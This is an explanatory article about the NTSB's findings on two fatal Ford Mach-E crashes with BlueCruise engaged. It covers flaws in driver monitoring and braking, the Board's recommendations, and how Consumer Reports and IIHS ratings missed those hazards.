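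An attentive driver would have had time to react. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at that speed. A woman driving ahead of the Ford estimated that she had changed lanes to avoid the Honda 5 to 15 seconds before the crash. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The Board determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, probably by the navigation display. It attributed the distraction to "overreliance on the vehicle's hands-free partial automation system" and to his disengagement from driving. The contributing factors were the inability of the Ford's partial automation, including AEB, to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, which may have been due to its driver's impairment.

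### Philadelphia

The second crash happened at 3:16 am on Interstate 95, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. According to the police, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra and the Elantra driver was getting out when a 23-year-old woman driving her Mach-E hit the Elantra. Both men died.

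| Seconds before impact | What the Ford recorded |
|---|---|
| 86 | BlueCruise in hands-free mode at 78 mph |
| 26 | A chime and a message, because the driver had looked away for at least 5 seconds |
| 23 | Driver's eyes on the road |
| 5 to 0 | Driver's gaze towards the windscreen throughout, speed 71–72 mph |
| 2.0 and 1.8 | A moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle ahead |
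| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence level of 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 to 0 | The car requests a collision warning |
| 0 | Impact at 72.4 mph, with no braking or evasive steering by driver or car |

AEB was also on in this car, but it brakes only at a confidence level of 5. The NTSB could not tell whether the driver received the collision warning, which would have come too late anyway.

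The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. It may have hidden them from the Ford driver until late, but the Ford stored only two seconds of sensor data before the crash, so investigators could not determine when the Hyundai changed lanes. With a clear view, a driver could see at least 160 metres around the bend. Covering 160 metres takes 5 seconds at 71 mph and nearly 8 seconds at 45 mph.

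Based on the driver-facing camera's data, the driver appeared to be watching the road. But the one image the camera saved, from two seconds before impact, shows her left hand around a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, probably a phone. Phone records show no call or text at that moment, but they would not show whether she was using other apps. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit, and a laboratory also found the active ingredient of cannabis in her blood.

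The Board determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely from her phone. It attributed the distraction to "overreliance on and misuse of" the system. Her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, contributed to the crash, as did Ford's "inadequate integration of its active speed management system", which permitted excessive speed.

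### What the investigators criticised in the design

The camera's timer restarts too easily. BlueCruise first alerts a driver who has looked away continuously for five seconds, but a glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds resets the count. In principle, a driver could look at the road for about 4% of the time and never get an alert. The three looks at the screen in San Antonio lasted 1.0 to 1.6 seconds each, too short to trigger one.

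Euro NCAP's current test requires a warning when short glances away add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds, and only a two-second look at the road restarts the count. The NTSB wants US cars to detect this pattern too. Such a system might not have prevented the San Antonio crash, because the driver had already received two alerts and gone back to the screen.

The camera also can't detect anything between the top of the steering wheel and the windscreen, because it sits on the steering column facing the driver. In November 2024, investigators had a man sit in a parked Mach-E and look at a phone held where the Philadelphia driver seems to have held hers. The system classified him as looking at the road, whether the phone was upright or sideways.

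Drivers could not rely on either the cruise control or AEB to stop for the vehicles ahead. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit because at long range sensors can mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warns that the system does not prevent crashes, but it does not mention the 65 mph limit.

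AEB has no such speed limit for vehicles ahead, but it brakes only on strong evidence from the camera and radar together. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this type to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. The NTSB agreed that both crashes were likely beyond what the cars' AEB could do. So at 75 mph at night with BlueCruise on, the driver was the only dependable safeguard against hitting a stopped car.

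A federal rule that applies to most new cars from September 2029 will require AEB to avoid stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night, and to at least activate at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated how this might have changed the San Antonio crash. If a car doing 74 mph started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, about 45 metres, it would hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. According to a study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash falls from about 76% at 74 mph to less than 1% at 39 mph.

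Drivers can also turn AEB off and keep using BlueCruise. The NTSB criticised this option because it removes a layer of protection when drivers may be less attentive. Neither driver in the two crashes had turned AEB off.

Speed mattered more in Philadelphia. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control follows the speed limit, but drivers can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph or leave it off while using BlueCruise. The NTSB inferred that it was off, because the car was going more than 70 mph and the system should have allowed at most 65 in the 45 mph work zone. That inference assumes the car's camera had read the work zone signs. If the system had instead used the car's map, which still gave the normal limit of 55 mph, it would have allowed 75. Either way, Ford's design let BlueCruise operate at more than 70 mph in a work zone.

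### Recommendations, Ford's defence and the NHTSA investigation

The Board adopted its findings on 31 March 2026 and made six new recommendations:

- Ford should make the camera system in new vehicles detect accumulated short glances, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and time its alerts to keep eyes-off-road time short.
- Ford should make BlueCruise in new vehicles work only with AEB on, and set speed tolerances that suit the system's abilities and the road.
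- NHTSA should require driver monitoring with similar abilities in all new Level 2 cars.
- NHTSA should require these cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of crashes that it must report.
- NHTSA should require them to record data such as whether the system was on and which alerts it gave.
- The US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds.

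The Board also repeated an earlier recommendation that new cars detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving. Such a system would address the Philadelphia driver's impairment directly, whereas better distraction alerts would still depend on a drunk driver reacting to them.

Both recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles, so Ford could follow them without changing the Mach-Es already on the road. Ford told investigators that its treatment of stationary vehicles balanced missed hazards against false braking, and that it believed this was consistent with the rest of the industry. That is a reasonable defence of the sensors' limits, but it doesn't justify leaving the 65 mph limit out of the manual or letting a 0.2-second glance reset the timer.

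NHTSA, which can seek a recall, opened its own preliminary evaluation in April 2024 and confirmed that BlueCruise had been on just before both collisions. In January 2025, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, as TFLcar's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Ford’s BlueCruise System* (2025) reported. The investigation covers 129,222 Mach-Es, according to EVMagz, and is meant partly to evaluate whether drivers can respond when a situation exceeds the system's limits.

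By June 2025, NHTSA knew of four frontal collisions involving Mach-Es equipped with BlueCruise, including the two fatal ones, according to its letter asking Ford for more data, *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). The agency does not appear to have announced a recall or other outcome since.

### How the failures compare with Consumer Reports' tests

Both crash cars had BlueCruise 1.0, the version installed at the factory and the latest available for them at the time. Consumer Reports tested BlueCruise in late 2022 but doesn't list a version number. The version it tested was probably similar in at least two respects, since Consumer Reports and the NTSB both describe a system that gives a first alert after about five seconds and slows the car to about 6 mph if the driver never responds.

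The table compares the NTSB's criticisms with the tests that Consumer Reports has described for its 2020 and 2022–23 rounds.

| Problem in the NTSB investigation | Covered by Consumer Reports? | BlueCruise's mark |
|---|---|---|
| First alert only after five seconds | Yes | Part of 9/10 for engagement |
| A 0.2-second glance restarts the timer | Alerts for looking away, but no described test of repeated short glances | Part of the same 9 |
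| A phone above the wheel counts as the road | Attempts to trick the monitor, but no described test of this position | Part of the same 9 |
| Hands-free driving in a work zone | Limits on where the system works, but no described test of work zones | Part of 9/10 for clear when safe to use |
| No slowing for stationary vehicles above 65 mph | Speed control, but no described test of a stopped car at 70 mph | Part of 9/10 for capability |
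| AEB did not brake, and drivers can turn it off | No | None |
| Set speeds far above the limit | No described test | None |
| Use by a drunk driver | No described test | None |

The 9 for engagement is defensible as a comparison with other systems, most of which warned drivers later. The NTSB considers Ford's camera an improvement on steering sensors alone. But a buyer could easily take 9 out of 10 to mean that the system nearly always keeps drivers attentive. In San Antonio, the camera worked as Ford intended, and the driver still spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at a screen.

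Other features that Consumer Reports scored made no difference in these crashes. Consumer Reports ranked Ford first partly because of shared steering, but neither driver was steering. BlueCruise scored only 6 for its unresponsive-driver procedure, which never started because the monitoring system classified both drivers as attentive.

The largest omission from Consumer Reports' tests is braking for a stopped car. The NTSB says that Consumer Reports does not evaluate adaptive cruise control, but that is too broad, because the tests cover how the system slows for a car that cuts in and how it behaves at a stop. A system can do both smoothly and still not brake for a car that was already stationary when the system approached it. Euro NCAP tests this situation at up to 130 km/h (81 mph), so such a test is practical.

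IIHS gave BlueCruise a poor overall rating, although the NTSB also says that both Consumer Reports and IIHS rated it favourably compared with other systems. The poor rating was not a much better warning of these crashes than the 84 points, because it came from the safety features category, and both drivers were belted and had AEB on. The most relevant IIHS result, though less prominent, was that BlueCruise failed to detect that a driver's hands were busy with a phone-sized block, which is close to what seems to have happened in Philadelphia.

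In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy thanked IIHS and Consumer Reports for rating these systems when the government does not. She also said she avoids lane centering in her own Subaru because she knows she would get distracted.

### What can be inferred from two crashes

The crashes don't show that BlueCruise is less safe than systems with lower scores. Comparing their safety would require crash rates, and nobody has published how many miles comparable drivers cover with each system on. Even with the mileage, two fatal crashes would be too few for a useful estimate, because the long-run average over the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7.

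The federal crash reports can't settle the question either. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes with a Level 2 system on and Tesla reported 2,439, according to the NTSB. But Ford's cars do not automatically alert the company when an airbag deploys with BlueCruise on. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Ford could easily have missed other crashes, especially less serious ones.

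Also, a lower-scored system probably would not have prevented these two crashes. A steering sensor might have registered the Philadelphia driver's forearms, which were resting on the wheel, as hands. Teslas on Autopilot have also hit stationary vehicles, including a fire truck in Culver City, California, in 2018. If Ford is right about the limits of current sensors, many rival systems would have had the same difficulty at that speed in the dark.

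The investigation establishes that a system can score 84 and still have serious hazards that the tests did not examine. This conclusion doesn't depend on crash rates, because any Mach-E with the same version and settings would fail to slow for a stationary car at 75 mph unless AEB intervened, and its timer would restart after a 0.2-second glance.
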